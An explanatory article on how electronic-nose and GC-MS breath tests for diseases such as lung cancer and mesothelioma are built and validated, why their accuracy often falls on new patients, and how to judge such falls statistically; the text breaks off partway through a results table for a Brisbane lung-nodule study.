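# Why AI breath tests and other machine diagnostics fail external validation, and what that means for assuring AI before deployment

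## How a breath test works and how its accuracy is measured

A diagnostic breath test measures the gases a person exhales and uses their pattern to predict whether the person has a disease. Research groups have built such tests for cancers, infections and chronic lung diseases. Many of the tests use an electronic nose (eNose), an array of sensors that each respond to many gases, with an algorithm that classifies their combined response. *Cross-site validation of lung cancer diagnosis by electronic nose with deep learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) describes an eNose model trained to detect lung cancer at a regional hospital in Hsin-Chu, Taiwan. The model scored an AUC of 0.89 on 50 people from that hospital who were not in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model, unchanged, scored 0.61 on 63 people at a sister hospital in Taipei, 60 km away,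 even though staff at both hospitals knew the device well and followed the same protocol.

The same model can get both accuracy figures because of how the test turns a breath sample into a diagnosis and which people a study includes when measuring accuracy.

### From the lung to the sensor

Breath contains trace amounts of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based chemicals that are gases at room temperature. *Progress and challenges of developing volatile metabolites from exhaled breath* (Chou, Godbeer and colleagues, 2024), a review by staff of the breath-analysis company Owlstone Medical, puts the number of VOCs reported in breath at 1,488. Some come from the body's own metabolism. The liver produces acetone when it breaks down fat, and researchers usually trace isoprene to the pathway that makes cholesterol. Both pass from the blood into the air deep in the lungs.

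Much of the rest has little to do with the patient's organs. Food and drink can add dozens of features to a person's breath within minutes, according to *Real-Time Breath Diagnostics* (Thavasi, Choradia and colleagues, 2026). Gut bacteria also contribute compounds, which shift with diet. Smoking adds chemicals directly and changes the airways, so its effects on breath remain after a person has stopped for the day. Solvents inhaled from room air in one breath are exhaled over many later ones, so they can look just like compounds made in the body. One study that Chou and colleagues cite estimated that background contaminants made up more than 70% of its breath signal. Any compounds from a tumour are mixed with these others, which vary with the person's diet and surroundings.

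Collection protocols are designed to keep the mixture steady. Many discard the first air exhaled, called dead-space air, because it comes from the upper airways and has exchanged no gas with the blood. The Taiwanese participants fasted for four hours, avoided cigarettes and alcohol, then took a deep breath and blew through a filter into two one-litre foil bags. The first bag caught the dead-space air, and only the second went to the sensors. Other devices need no bag. In *Diagnostic performance of eNose technology in detecting colorectal cancer recurrence*, Schoenaker, van Westreenen and colleagues (2026) tested whether breath could show that bowel cancer had returned after surgery. Their patients wore a nose clip and breathed into an eNose for five minutes through a mouthpiece with carbon filters, which clean the incoming air. Both methods can alter the sample. Bags can leak and give off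 chemicals such as phenol, and Scarlata, Finamore and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Electronic Noses in Phenotyping Patients*, warn that VOCs in a bag become unstable within hours.

Both of these devices use metal-oxide sensors. Bellaire, Rawashdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Adsorptive Gas Sensor Response Forecasting to Enable Breath-by-Breath Analysis*, describe the chemistry. A heater warms a thin film, typically of tin dioxide. In clean air, oxygen sticks to the film and binds its free electrons, so the film conducts poorly. When a VOC arrives, it reacts with the oxygen and sets the electrons free again:

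O⁻ + R → RO + e⁻

Here R can be a VOC, carbon monoxide or any other gas that reacts this way. The circuit measures the rise in conductance but cannot identify the gas that caused it. An array partly solves this problem because sensors with different coatings respond to the same gas to different degrees. The pattern of responses across the array is the breathprint.

These sensors are also slow. People breathe 12 to 20 times a minute, and most metal-oxide sensors take much longer than one breath to settle. Bellaire and colleagues therefore pumped stored breath over theirs for 90 seconds, then flushed the chamber with room air for four minutes. The output is a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Residue from one patient can remain when the next is tested, so the device in *The accuracy of an electronic nose to diagnose tuberculosis* heats its sensors for about ten minutes between patients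 to burn it off. According to the same paper, even sensors cut from one wafer differ slightly in thickness and in how they age, so the software normalises the data to compensate.

### From curves to a diagnosis

A classifier works on numbers taken from the curves. The eNose in the bowel-cancer study cycles the temperature of its three sensors between 260 and 320 °C and records 64 × 36 conductivity values from each, or 6,912 numbers per person. Software then compresses these to 17 with singular value decomposition, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Those directions need not be the ones in which sick and healthy people differ, because a change of device or a recent meal can also make the data vary. Lee and colleagues instead turned the signals of 14 sensors into 14 images of 16 × 16 points, 3,584 numbers in all, which they fed to a neural network.

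During training, an algorithm receives these numbers together with each person's known diagnosis and fits a rule that predicts the diagnosis from the numbers. The rule produces a score. In *Detecting head and neck squamous carcinoma using a portable handheld electronic nose*, for example, a neural network gives each breath a value between −1 and 1, and a cut-off turns that value into "benign" or "malignant". Schoenaker and colleagues chose a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and counted anyone who scored above a cut-off of −0.63 as a suspected recurrence.

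An eNose produces a pattern without identifying any chemical. The laboratory alternative, gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS), separates the mixture so that compounds reach the detector at different times, then identifies each by the masses of its fragments. Scarlata and colleagues describe GC-MS as precise but expensive, bulky and dependent on specialists, whereas an eNose is fairly cheap and easy to use. However, problems are harder to trace with an eNose. A GC-MS user who finds that a model relies on phenol can suspect that it came from the sampling bag, but an eNose user has only a pattern to go on. Chou and colleagues add that patterns from one device are often hard to transfer to another. The response of GC-MS also drifts over time, and many studies using it identify compounds only tentatively, by matching them against a public library.

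### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The bowel-cancer study set aside 99 of its patients for testing. Their results fit in a small table.

| | Cancer had returned | Cancer had not returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Test negative | 12 | 37 | 49 |
| Total | 25 | 74 | 99 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the test flags, here 13 of 25, or 0.52. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that it clears, here 37 of 74, or 0.50. Tossing a coin for each patient would do about as well. Of the 50 people who tested positive, 13 had a recurrence. This share, 26%, is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among those tested.

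Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. When Schoenaker and colleagues lowered theirs to −0.70, the test caught two more recurrences, raising sensitivity to 0.60. It also gave three more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other, because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

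The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c statistic, does not depend on choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. With 25 recurrences and 74 recurrence-free patients, there are 25 × 74 = 1,850 possible pairs of one patient with a recurrence and one without. The AUC in this group was 0.51, so the patient with the recurrence had the higher score in roughly 940 pairs.

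The AUC ignores the cut-off, so it can be high even when the test performs badly at the cut-off actually used. On the 307 patients who supplied the training data, the same model had an AUC of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 0.56, because the chosen cut-off raised a false alarm for almost half of the people without a recurrence. Similarly, if every score at a new hospital were 0.3 higher, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but the old cut-off would flag far more people.

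### Apparent, internal, temporal and external validation

That model's AUC was 0.90 on one group of patients and 0.51 on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which patients the researchers tested. Methodologists distinguish several kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of test | Who takes it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
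| Apparent performance | The people whose data trained the model | Whether the model can fit its own data | Whether it works for anybody else |
| Internal validation | Held-out or resampled people from the same cohort | Overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted chance quirks of its training patients | Reliance on anything the whole cohort shares, such as the room air, the devices or the way researchers picked the controls |
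| Temporal validation | People sampled in a period not used for training | Effects of time, such as ageing sensors or changed routines | Reliance on whatever stays constant at that site |
| External validation | People from another place, study or population, with the model unchanged | Reliance on the development site and its patients | Performance at the next site, or at this one in a few years |

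A model's apparent performance can greatly overstate its accuracy when the sample is small. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew smaller samples from the records of 20,207 trauma patients. On each sample they fitted a model with four real predictors of death and ten variables of random noise. With all the data, the AUC was 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above the true value.

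Internal validation corrects for this, and in the bowel-cancer study it was enough to expose the failure: a random split of one clinic's patients brought the AUC down from 0.90 to 0.51. But a random split leaves fewer people for training and few for testing, and researchers can repeat it until they get a result they like. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that use the whole cohort. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the cohort into parts, for example ten, then train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. In bootstrapping, they rebuild the model on many resampled copies of the cohort, measure how much better each model performs on its own copy than on the original cohort, and subtract the average difference from the apparent figure. Internal validation gives a better estimate of accuracy for patients like those already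 in the cohort, but not for anyone else.

The Taiwanese model scored 0.89 on a harder test, temporal validation, which splits the data by date of recruitment, but it still dropped to 0.61 in Taipei. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) report in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, that some methodologists consider temporal validation a weak form of external validation because the two groups differ only in when they were recruited. This is a serious limitation for a breath test, because the building, its air and often the device are the same in both periods.

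Recruiting at several hospitals does not by itself solve the problem. Lee and colleagues point to an earlier lung-cancer study that pooled 575 patients from several centres and randomly assigned 376 to training and 199 to testing. Such a split puts patients from every hospital that contributed more than a few into both sets. The model is therefore tested on patients from hospitals it was trained on, and the result cannot show how it would perform at a new one.

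Testing on a random split can even give a high score to a model that has learned nothing about disease. Suppose hospital A contributes 80 cancer patients and 20 controls, and hospital B contributes 20 cancer patients and 80 controls. A model that recognises only the air of hospital A, and classifies everyone there as a cancer patient, will have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 80% on a random split, but would do no better than chance at hospital C.

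The remedy is to split the data by hospital. In internal-external cross-validation, researchers train the model on all sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every site. Some models perform consistently in places they weren't trained on. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK, and when they held out one region at a time, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

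True external tests also have limits, most commonly their small size. The Taipei group had 28 people with lung cancer and 35 without, which gives the AUC of 0.61 a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.76. The drop from 0.89 is clear, but the data are consistent with either a useless test or a mediocre one. A rule of thumb in the guidance that Binuya and colleagues reviewed is to include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without. There is also no agreed number of external tests after which a model counts as valid everywhere. A good result at a second specialist hospital is weak evidence that a model will work in a family doctor's surgery, where patients are less ill and have other complaints.

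Published papers use these names loosely. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, avoids the term "validation data" because in machine learning it can also mean the data used to tune a model. *Advancing accuracy in breath testing for lung cancer* randomly divided 155 people into three sets and called one of them the external validation set, but the AUC of 0.96 on that set is an internal result. *A Study of Diagnostic Accuracy Using a Chemical Sensor Array* uses "external" for a test on people who joined the same study in 2018. The training data came from people recruited in 2016 and 2017, so this was a temporal test.

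## What happened when breath tests were tried on new patients

Most published accuracy figures for breath tests come from the same group of people on whom the researchers built the test. *Accuracy of the Electronic Nose Breath Tests in Clinical Application* (Yang, Chen and Tsai, 2021) pooled 44 eNose publications covering 5,728 people and diseases from appendicitis to Parkinson's. The pooled sensitivity was 90.0%, the specificity 88.4% and the AUC 0.93. None of the studies had an external validation, although the review's entry criteria did not exclude them, and few had even an independent test set. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that readers cannot generalise these figures to other populations.

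The figures are probably too high even for the populations they cover. The median study had 82 people. If a study tried several algorithms, the reviewers took the best result, and if it had both healthy controls and patients with benign disease, they used the healthy controls, who are usually easier to tell from the sick. The pooled AUC was still 0.93 in the 27 studies with a low risk of bias. But those ratings cover how researchers chose patients and carried out the tests, so a study can be rated at low risk without testing its model on new people.

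### Seven studies out of 46

Leopold, Bos and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of classification methods in breath analysis by electronic nose*, searched the literature up to the end of 2014 and found 46 eNose studies in people, seven of which included a test of the model on an independent dataset. The team requested the raw data from all seven and received four sets. They ran the statistical methods from the literature on each set and calculated the AUC three times: on the training patients, after leave-one-out cross-validation (train on everyone but one person, test on that person, repeat for each), and on the external patients.

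The cross-validated AUC was between 0.10 and 0.15 lower than the training AUC in every dataset. On the external patients, the AUC fell by a further 0.23 and 0.09 in two datasets and rose by 0.07 and 0.04 in the other two. No combination of methods gave consistent results between the internal and external tests, so a researcher could not have avoided the falls by picking a better algorithm in advance.

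*Diagnosis of ventilator-associated pneumonia using electronic nose sensor array signals* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2020) links the difference to where the new patients came from. In its account of Leopold's results, the models stayed accurate on new people from the same hospitals but lost accuracy at other hospitals. The Taiwanese lung-cancer model fits the same pattern, since it did well on later patients where it was developed and poorly in Taipei, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule.

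### Models that lost their accuracy

One of the largest drops in performance was in a breath test for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung that is strongly associated with asbestos. A research group at the University of Antwerp had reported that its test could tell 52 patients from 100 people with past asbestos exposure with 85% accuracy. The test used ion mobility spectrometry, which separates compounds by how fast their ions drift through a gas and records each as a numbered peak. The group later ran the external test itself and reported the result in *External Validation of a Breath-Based Prediction Model for Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* (Janssens, Schillebeeckx and colleagues, 2022).

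Janssens and colleagues first needed a single model to test, because the 85% came from leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a slightly different model for each person left out. They fitted one to the original data, using the compounds that had mattered most the first time. It relied on 11 of them and scored 87% in cross-validation. Between October 2018 and November 2021, they sampled 47 new patients and 76 new asbestos-exposed controls, using the same type of instrument and the same protocol, and applied the model with its original cut-off.

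The model's accuracy was 41%, whereas declaring everybody free of cancer would have been right 62% of the time. The model flagged 25 of the 47 patients (53%) and 51 of the 76 controls (67%). A gap of that size can easily arise by chance in groups this small, so the model's results on these people were probably unrelated to cancer rather than inversely related to it.

The cause is unclear. The new patients were on average 70 years old and the original patients 66, but only one of the 11 compounds varied with age, and weakly. The team had also added a viral filter to the device during the pandemic. They compared three samples with the filter and three without, all from one healthy person, and found no significant effect, but six samples could have revealed only a large effect. Among the controls, 35 of the original 100 had pleural plaques, a benign scarring caused by asbestos, compared with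 6 of the new 76. That should, if anything, have made the new controls easier to tell from patients. Janssens and colleagues also suggest that the model was overfitted, because they had built it to fit the first group as closely as possible.

The researchers then refitted the model to the 123 new people, using only the original 11 compounds. The refitted model kept four of them and reached 73% accuracy, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 62%. The 73% comes from cross-validation on the new group, the same kind of evidence that had produced the 87%, although the abstract describes this version as "more generalisable". The refit suggests that some of the compounds carry real information about the disease, but the new weights would have to be tested on a third group to find out whether they work on other people.

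In a much smaller study, one model's accuracy fell in the same way on new patients, while another's did not. Sas, Cherecheș-Panța and colleagues (2023), in *Breath Prints for Diagnosing Asthma in Children*, trained two models at a children's hospital in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, one on 11 children and the other on 12. In cross-validation the first was right 64% of the time and the second 90%. They then tested both on 17 other children, nine with asthma and eight with chronic diseases outside the lungs. The first model was again right 64% of the time, but the second was right only 58% of the time. Sas and colleagues call this external validation, but all the children came from the same clinic within the same five months and blew into the same type of bag in the same room, so a change of hospital can't explain the second model's fall.

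Performance can also fall on new patients when a breath test identifies individual chemicals. In *Gas chromatography-mass spectrometry exhaled breath analysis for phenotyping interstitial lung disease* (March 2026), van der Sar, Simons and colleagues used GC-MS on 53 people with interstitial lung disease, a group of rare diseases that inflame or scar the lungs. They tried to distinguish patients with mostly scarring from those with mostly inflammation or a mixture. The AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 in training, but from 0.63 to 0.84 in an external group of patients. The researchers call the task "challenging" and argue for setting the validation steps before searching for compounds.

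### New patients from the same hospitals

Some models had modest accuracy in training and about the same accuracy in new patients. *Exhaled breath profiling for diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Bos, Schultz and Sterk, 2014) describes a test of an eNose on ventilated patients in an Amsterdam intensive care unit. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung injury in which fluid fills the lungs, and doctors often confuse it with pneumonia or heart failure. The team sampled patients in three periods of about three months each, trained the model on the first two (40 patients with ARDS, 66 without) and tested it on the third (18 with, 26 without). The AUC was 0.72 in training and 0.71 in the later patients. A second device from the same manufacturer gave an AUC of 0.73.

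Bos and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses at random and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. Only 27 of the shuffled runs gave a higher AUC than the real one, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The setting helped, however, because the building, staff and ventilator tubing stayed the same throughout. The sensors did drift, and the team removed the trend by fitting a straight line to the readings from each period. A doctor testing the first patient of a new period couldn't make that correction, because there would be no earlier readings from that period to fit. The controls also excluded the 30 patients who had pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. The model distinguished those patients from ARDS patients with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65.

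The 575-person lung-cancer study that Lee and colleagues criticised for mixing its hospitals was originally planned as a larger external validation. Nationaal Trial Register's *Performance of the Aeonose™ as a diagnostic tool to detect lung cancer*, the Dutch registration from May 2018, describes a validation in 800 people, with support from the device's maker, The eNose Company. The model to be tested had an AUC of 0.76 in 290 people. By the time of the study, though, there was a second generation of the device. According to University of Twente's *Detection of lung cancer in exhaled breath with electronic nose technology* (2022), a summary of the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, the team therefore set the old data aside, recruited new people, and split them into a training and a validation group, so the 290-person model never had its planned external test.

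Recruiting several hundred patients takes years, and manufacturers often change their hardware in the meantime. To get around this, the thesis proposes developing and validating a model at the same time. That is practical, but it is an easier test than the one described in the registration.

*Diagnosing Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer by Exhaled Breath Profiling* (Kort, Brusse-Keizer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new model, using breath alone, had an AUC of 0.83 in the 376 training subjects and 0.79 in the 199 validation subjects. Adding age, sex and smoking history raised these to 0.87 and 0.86. In the validation group, sensitivity was 95% and specificity was 49%. Judged by AUC, the model therefore performed nearly as well on new people from the same pool of hospitals, tested on several devices, as it had on the training subjects.

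However, more than half of the people without cancer were healthy volunteers. Healio's *Breath data, simple clinical factors identify patients with non-small cell lung cancer* (2023) gives results for 55 people with suspected lung cancer whose records were complete enough to compare the breath model with the Mayo Clinic's risk calculator, which uses scan results. The breath model caught 35 of the 37 cancers, and the calculator caught 31. Of the 18 people without cancer, the breath model cleared 4 and the calculator cleared 11. In an editorial quoted by Healio, Michael Kammer and Rafael Paez of Vanderbilt University ask for an external validation of the locked model and then a study of whether patients benefit.

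### Models that held up elsewhere

The best evidence in favour of breath tests comes from another Dutch device, the SpiroNose, made by Breathomix. It has seven metal-oxide sensors for breath and seven identical ones for room air, so that the software can correct for the surroundings. *Prospective Detection of Early Lung Cancer in Patients With COPD* (De Vries, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) reports its use on 682 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that raises the risk of lung cancer, and on 211 people who already had lung cancer.

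De Vries and colleagues first trained a model to separate the two groups. Its AUC was 0.89 on a random two-thirds of the patients and 0.86 on the remaining third. But many of the cancer patients did not have COPD, so a model could do fairly well by detecting COPD instead of cancer. When the researchers left out the cancer patients who had both diseases, the AUC for the whole group rose from 0.86 to 0.95, as one would expect if the model was partly detecting COPD.

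The second analysis avoids the problem because everyone in it had COPD. Within two years of the breath test, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 37 of the 682 patients. The breathprints taken at the start already distinguished these 37 from the others, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 89%. Nobody had a CT scan at the start, so some of the tumours may already have been large enough to show up on one.

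Buma, Muntinghe-Wagenaar and colleagues (2025), in *Lung cancer detection by electronic nose analysis of exhaled breath*, then tested the published model on new patients. Between March 2019 and November 2023 they recruited 364 people with suspected lung cancer who had been referred to outpatient clinics at two university hospitals, Radboudumc and UMCG. Of these, 116 had COPD, and in that group the model's AUC was 0.92. This is a strong result because the patients were new, the recruitment period was mostly later than the original study's, and every control had symptoms or a scan that had worried a doctor.

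Much stayed the same between the two studies. Both took place in Dutch hospitals, with the same type of device and the same style of cloud-based analysis. Radboudumc also appears among the affiliations of the 2023 paper. Rianne de Vries, who declared a substantial interest in Breathomix in that paper, and Peter Sterk, an adviser to the company with a smaller stake, are authors of both studies. None of this makes the result wrong, but a test in another country, by people with no stake in the company, would strengthen the evidence considerably.

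The result is also less certain for people without cancer than for people with it, because 98 of the 116 COPD patients had lung cancer and only 18 did not. At a cut-off that caught 95% of cancers, the model correctly cleared 13 of those 18, a specificity of 72% (95% interval about 49% to 88%). It also missed 5 cancers, so only 13 of its 18 negative results were correct. *Lung cancer detection by electronic nose* (Buma and van den Heuvel, 2025), a commentary by two of the study's authors, suggests that at least 95% of negative results should be correct in a hospital, compared with 72% here. It concludes that current eNoses may not be accurate enough to use alone in hospitals, and that nobody has yet measured their accuracy in screening, where fewer than 2% of people have lung cancer.

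In all 364 patients, most of whom did not have COPD, the same model's AUC was 0.80. Buma and colleagues also trained a new model for this wider group and tested it on 121 people they had kept out of the training data, where its AUC was 0.83. Those 121 people came from the same two clinics as the training data, so the 0.83 is weaker evidence than the 0.92.

The broader of the two favourable studies, *International validation of electronic nose technology as a diagnostic tool* (Formsma, Van Der Sar and colleagues, 2026), used the SpiroNose on 587 people with fibrotic (scarring) interstitial lung disease at five specialist centres in several countries. The researchers trained their models at some of the centres and tested them at the others. For models that separated one type of the disease from all the rest, AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 in training and from 0.75 to 0.95 at the other centres.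 For models that distinguished between six types, AUCs fell from 0.95–0.98 in training to 0.83–0.93 at the other centres.

A model that had only recognised the air or the habits of its training hospitals could not have scored like this, so Formsma and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that an eNose can detect disease across countries. The manufacturer also seems to have been less involved. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Exhaled Breath Analysis Using eNose Technology as a Biomarker* lists Erasmus University as the sponsor, and neither de Vries nor Sterk co-wrote the paper. However, the centres were similar, as all were expert centres using the same device on patients who already had a firm diagnosis and visible scarring on a scan. *Exhaled breath analysis by use of eNose technology* (Moor, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported that the device could separate types of interstitial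 lung disease at a single centre, but Formsma and colleagues trained new models for the 2026 paper instead of testing the earlier ones.

### Telling a real fall from chance

The table shows each test's first result beside its later one. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, except in the last two rows, where they show the range across several comparisons. An asterisk marks an approximate interval calculated from the published percentage and the number of children.

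| Test and study | Who the new people were | Measure | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma, Janssens and colleagues | 123 people sampled years later by the same group | Accuracy | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Childhood asthma, first model, Sas and colleagues | 17 children at the same clinic | Accuracy | 0.64 (0.35–0.85)* | 0.64 (0.41–0.83)* |
| Childhood asthma, second model | The same 17 children | Accuracy | 0.90 (0.63–0.98)* | 0.58 (0.36–0.78)* |
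| ARDS, Bos and colleagues | 44 later patients in the same unit | AUC | 0.72 (0.63–0.82) | 0.71 (0.54–0.87) |
| Lung cancer, breath only, Kort and colleagues | 199 people from the same pool of hospitals | AUC | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 0.79 (0.72–0.85) |
| Lung cancer, breath plus age, sex and smoking | The same 199 people | AUC | 0.87 (0.83–0.90) | 0.86 (0.81–0.91) |
| Lung cancer in COPD, Buma and colleagues | 116 COPD patients at two Dutch clinics | AUC | 0.90 (0.84–0.95) | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) |
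| The same model, wider use | All 364 patients at those clinics | AUC | 0.90 (0.84–0.95) | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Types of lung scarring, one against the rest, Formsma and colleagues | Patients at centres not used for training | AUC | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Scarring or inflammation, GC-MS, van der Sar and colleagues | Patients from an external group | AUC | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

A fall in performance can be statistically significant even when the two confidence intervals overlap, though readers often put such falls down to chance. It is better to calculate an interval for the fall itself. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error. For two separate groups of people, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

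Take the COPD model when Buma and colleagues applied it to all their patients. The first interval, 0.84 to 0.95, gives a standard error of 0.028, and the second, 0.75 to 0.85, gives 0.026. Then

√(0.028² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.038, and 1.96 × 0.038 ≈ 0.07.

The AUC fell by 0.10, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.17. The original intervals for the two AUCs overlap slightly, but chance would not readily produce a fall this large. The AUC probably fell because most of the wider group did not have COPD, the disease for which de Vries and colleagues had built the model.

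The same calculation gives a fall of 46 percentage points for mesothelioma, with an interval from about 36 to 56, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. For lung cancer in COPD patients, the AUC rose by 0.02, and the interval rules out a fall of much more than 0.07. For ARDS, the AUC fell by only 0.01, but the interval runs from a gain of 0.18 to a loss of 0.20. With 44 patients in the later group, the study could have missed a serious loss of accuracy, so the evidence that performance held up is weaker for ARDS than for lung cancer in COPD.

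The asthma study is even smaller. If the second model was right for 11 of its 12 training children and 10 of the 17 new ones, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the model's true accuracy were unchanged. Chance can also raise a result. In the study by Kort and colleagues, age, sex and smoking history alone gave an AUC of 0.67 in the training group and 0.75 in the validation group. Testing a rule based on these three facts on new patients does not improve the rule, and with these two sample sizes the difference of 0.08 could be due to chance.

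These calculations are approximate, because the intervals are not quite symmetrical when an AUC is close to 1 and cross-validated results are less independent than the formula assumes. A fall that passes the test may also come from how the model was chosen. Researchers tend to follow up the model that did best, and the best of several results is usually partly lucky, so that model's next result will be lower on average, even at the same hospital with the same kind of patients.

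### Which results reach print

The studies in the table are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often breath tests fail. Yang and colleagues checked for missing studies with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. In their plot, the small studies tended to report high accuracy, which would be expected if researchers had left small, disappointing studies unpublished. But small studies also overfit more easily, which would produce the same lopsided plot even if no studies were missing.

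The reviewers then removed 14 studies that reported at most one false positive or at most one false negative. The plot became roughly symmetrical and the pooled AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, so they considered the result fairly robust. Sensitivity and specificity fell more, to 83% and 82%. Removing these studies doesn't correct for any that were never published, so the true figures could be even lower.

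Researchers do sometimes report failures. Leopold's doctoral thesis, *Continuous glucose and exhaled breath analysis in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017), reports that an eNose could not accurately predict blood glucose in ventilated patients. A doctoral student has to account for the work whatever the result. A company or research group with a device to promote has less reason to publish a failed test, and more reason to publish a successful one with "validation" in its title.

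There are also incentives to report failures. Journals and later authors may give more attention to a fall from 87% to 41% than to one from 0.72 to 0.71, and a team proposing an updated model can make a stronger case for it if the old one did badly. Even the reanalysis by Leopold and colleagues depended on which groups were willing or able to share data. Three of the seven did not, and their models could have done better or worse than the other four.

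It helps when outsiders can see that a test took place before they know the results. *Early prediction of systemic treatment response in advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, by Buma, Muntinghe-Wagenaar and colleagues, provides data from an external validation of four published eNose models that predict whether lung-cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The study recruited patients at four Dutch centres between August 2018 and January 2025. The record describes the test without giving its results, and the deposited files include the patients' eNose and survival data.

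## Too many measurements and too few patients

The bowel-cancer eNose's AUC fell from 0.90 in the training patients to 0.51 in the held-out patients. Both groups came from a random split of one clinic's patients, so a change of hospital, device or season can't explain the drop. The likely cause is overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

A breath sample gives hundreds or thousands of measurements, but many studies have fewer than a hundred people. In a group that small, some measurements will be higher in the patients than in the controls by chance. The fitting procedure searches for differences between the two groups and cannot distinguish chance differences from real ones. If researchers then test the model on the same people, the chance differences it uses inflate its measured accuracy.

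### A worked example with pure noise

Suppose 52 patients and 23 controls each have 48 measurements that are unrelated to disease, in effect 48 columns of random numbers. The true AUC of every column is 0.5, but the AUC measured in 75 people will scatter around that value. For a continuous measurement, the standard deviation is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)] = √[76 / (12 × 52 × 23)] ≈ 0.073.

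A single useless column therefore has an AUC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of such studies.

The best of 48 columns does much better. A column that is lower in patients is as helpful as one that is higher, because the model can reverse it, so what matters is the distance from 0.5 in either direction. To find the typical best column, take the distance that all 48 stay within in half of all studies. Each column must then stay within it with a probability of 0.5^(1/48) ≈ 0.986, which on a bell curve corresponds to 2.45 standard deviations. The best useless column typically has an AUC of

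0.5 + 2.45 × 0.073 ≈ 0.68.

This assumes that the columns are independent. If compounds rise and fall together, there are fewer separate chances of a lucky result, so the figure is lower. Recording each compound only as present or absent also lowers it, to about 0.65 at most.

Most models combine several columns, which raises the score further. In this example, the AUCs of the ten best columns are on average 1.7 standard deviations from 0.5, which corresponds to a gap between patients and controls of about 0.43 times the spread of each column. If the model adds the ten together, reversing the sign of any column that is lower in patients, the gaps sum to 4.3 while the spread of the total grows only by a factor of √10, or 3.2. The two groups are then 1.35 spreads apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.83.

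A linear model that can weight its columns freely does better still. With p useless columns and n people, the squared distance D² between the groups averages

p × (n − 2) / (n − p − 3) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

and the AUC is roughly Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Eight useless columns give an apparent AUC of about 0.70, and all 48 give about 0.98. On new people, each of these models would score 0.5.

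### The Brisbane lung-nodule study

A real study with the same numbers of people and measurements appeared in September 2026. Chest CT scans often show small spots called nodules. Most are harmless, but checking can require a biopsy, which sometimes collapses a lung. In *Complementary Breath Profiling Using eNose and Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry for Noninvasive Triage*, Afridi, Hartel and colleagues (2026) tested whether breath analysis could help doctors decide which nodules to investigate first. Between August 2022 and March 2025, they recruited patients at one Brisbane hospital who had nodules 8 to 30 mm across, and sampled their breath before any biopsy. They counted a nodule without a biopsy as benign if it had stayed stable or disappeared after 12 months.

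The GC-MS analysis covered 75 people, 52 with cancer and 23 without, and found 296 compounds. The team kept the 48 that appeared in at least 30% of the samples and recorded each as present or absent. This filter ignored the diagnoses, so it didn't favour compounds that happened to separate the groups. Eleven of the 48 differed between the groups at p < 0.05, when chance alone would produce two or three. This suggests a real difference, although related compounds tend to cross the threshold together. The smallest p-value was 0.002, which would narrowly fail a Bonferroni correction for 48 comparisons (0.05/48 ≈ 0.001).

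The eNose analysis covered 89 people, 55 with cancer and 34 without, and used a 32-sensor device. For each instrument, the team fitted one model to clinical facts such as age and smoking, one to the breath data, and one to both. All the models used the adaptive lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero. The penalty limits overfitting, but the same small group of patients still determines which weights remain nonzero.

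| Model | Apparent AUC | After bootstrap correction | In leave-one-out testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts only, eNose group | 0.67 | – | – |
| eNose only | 0.86 | – | – |
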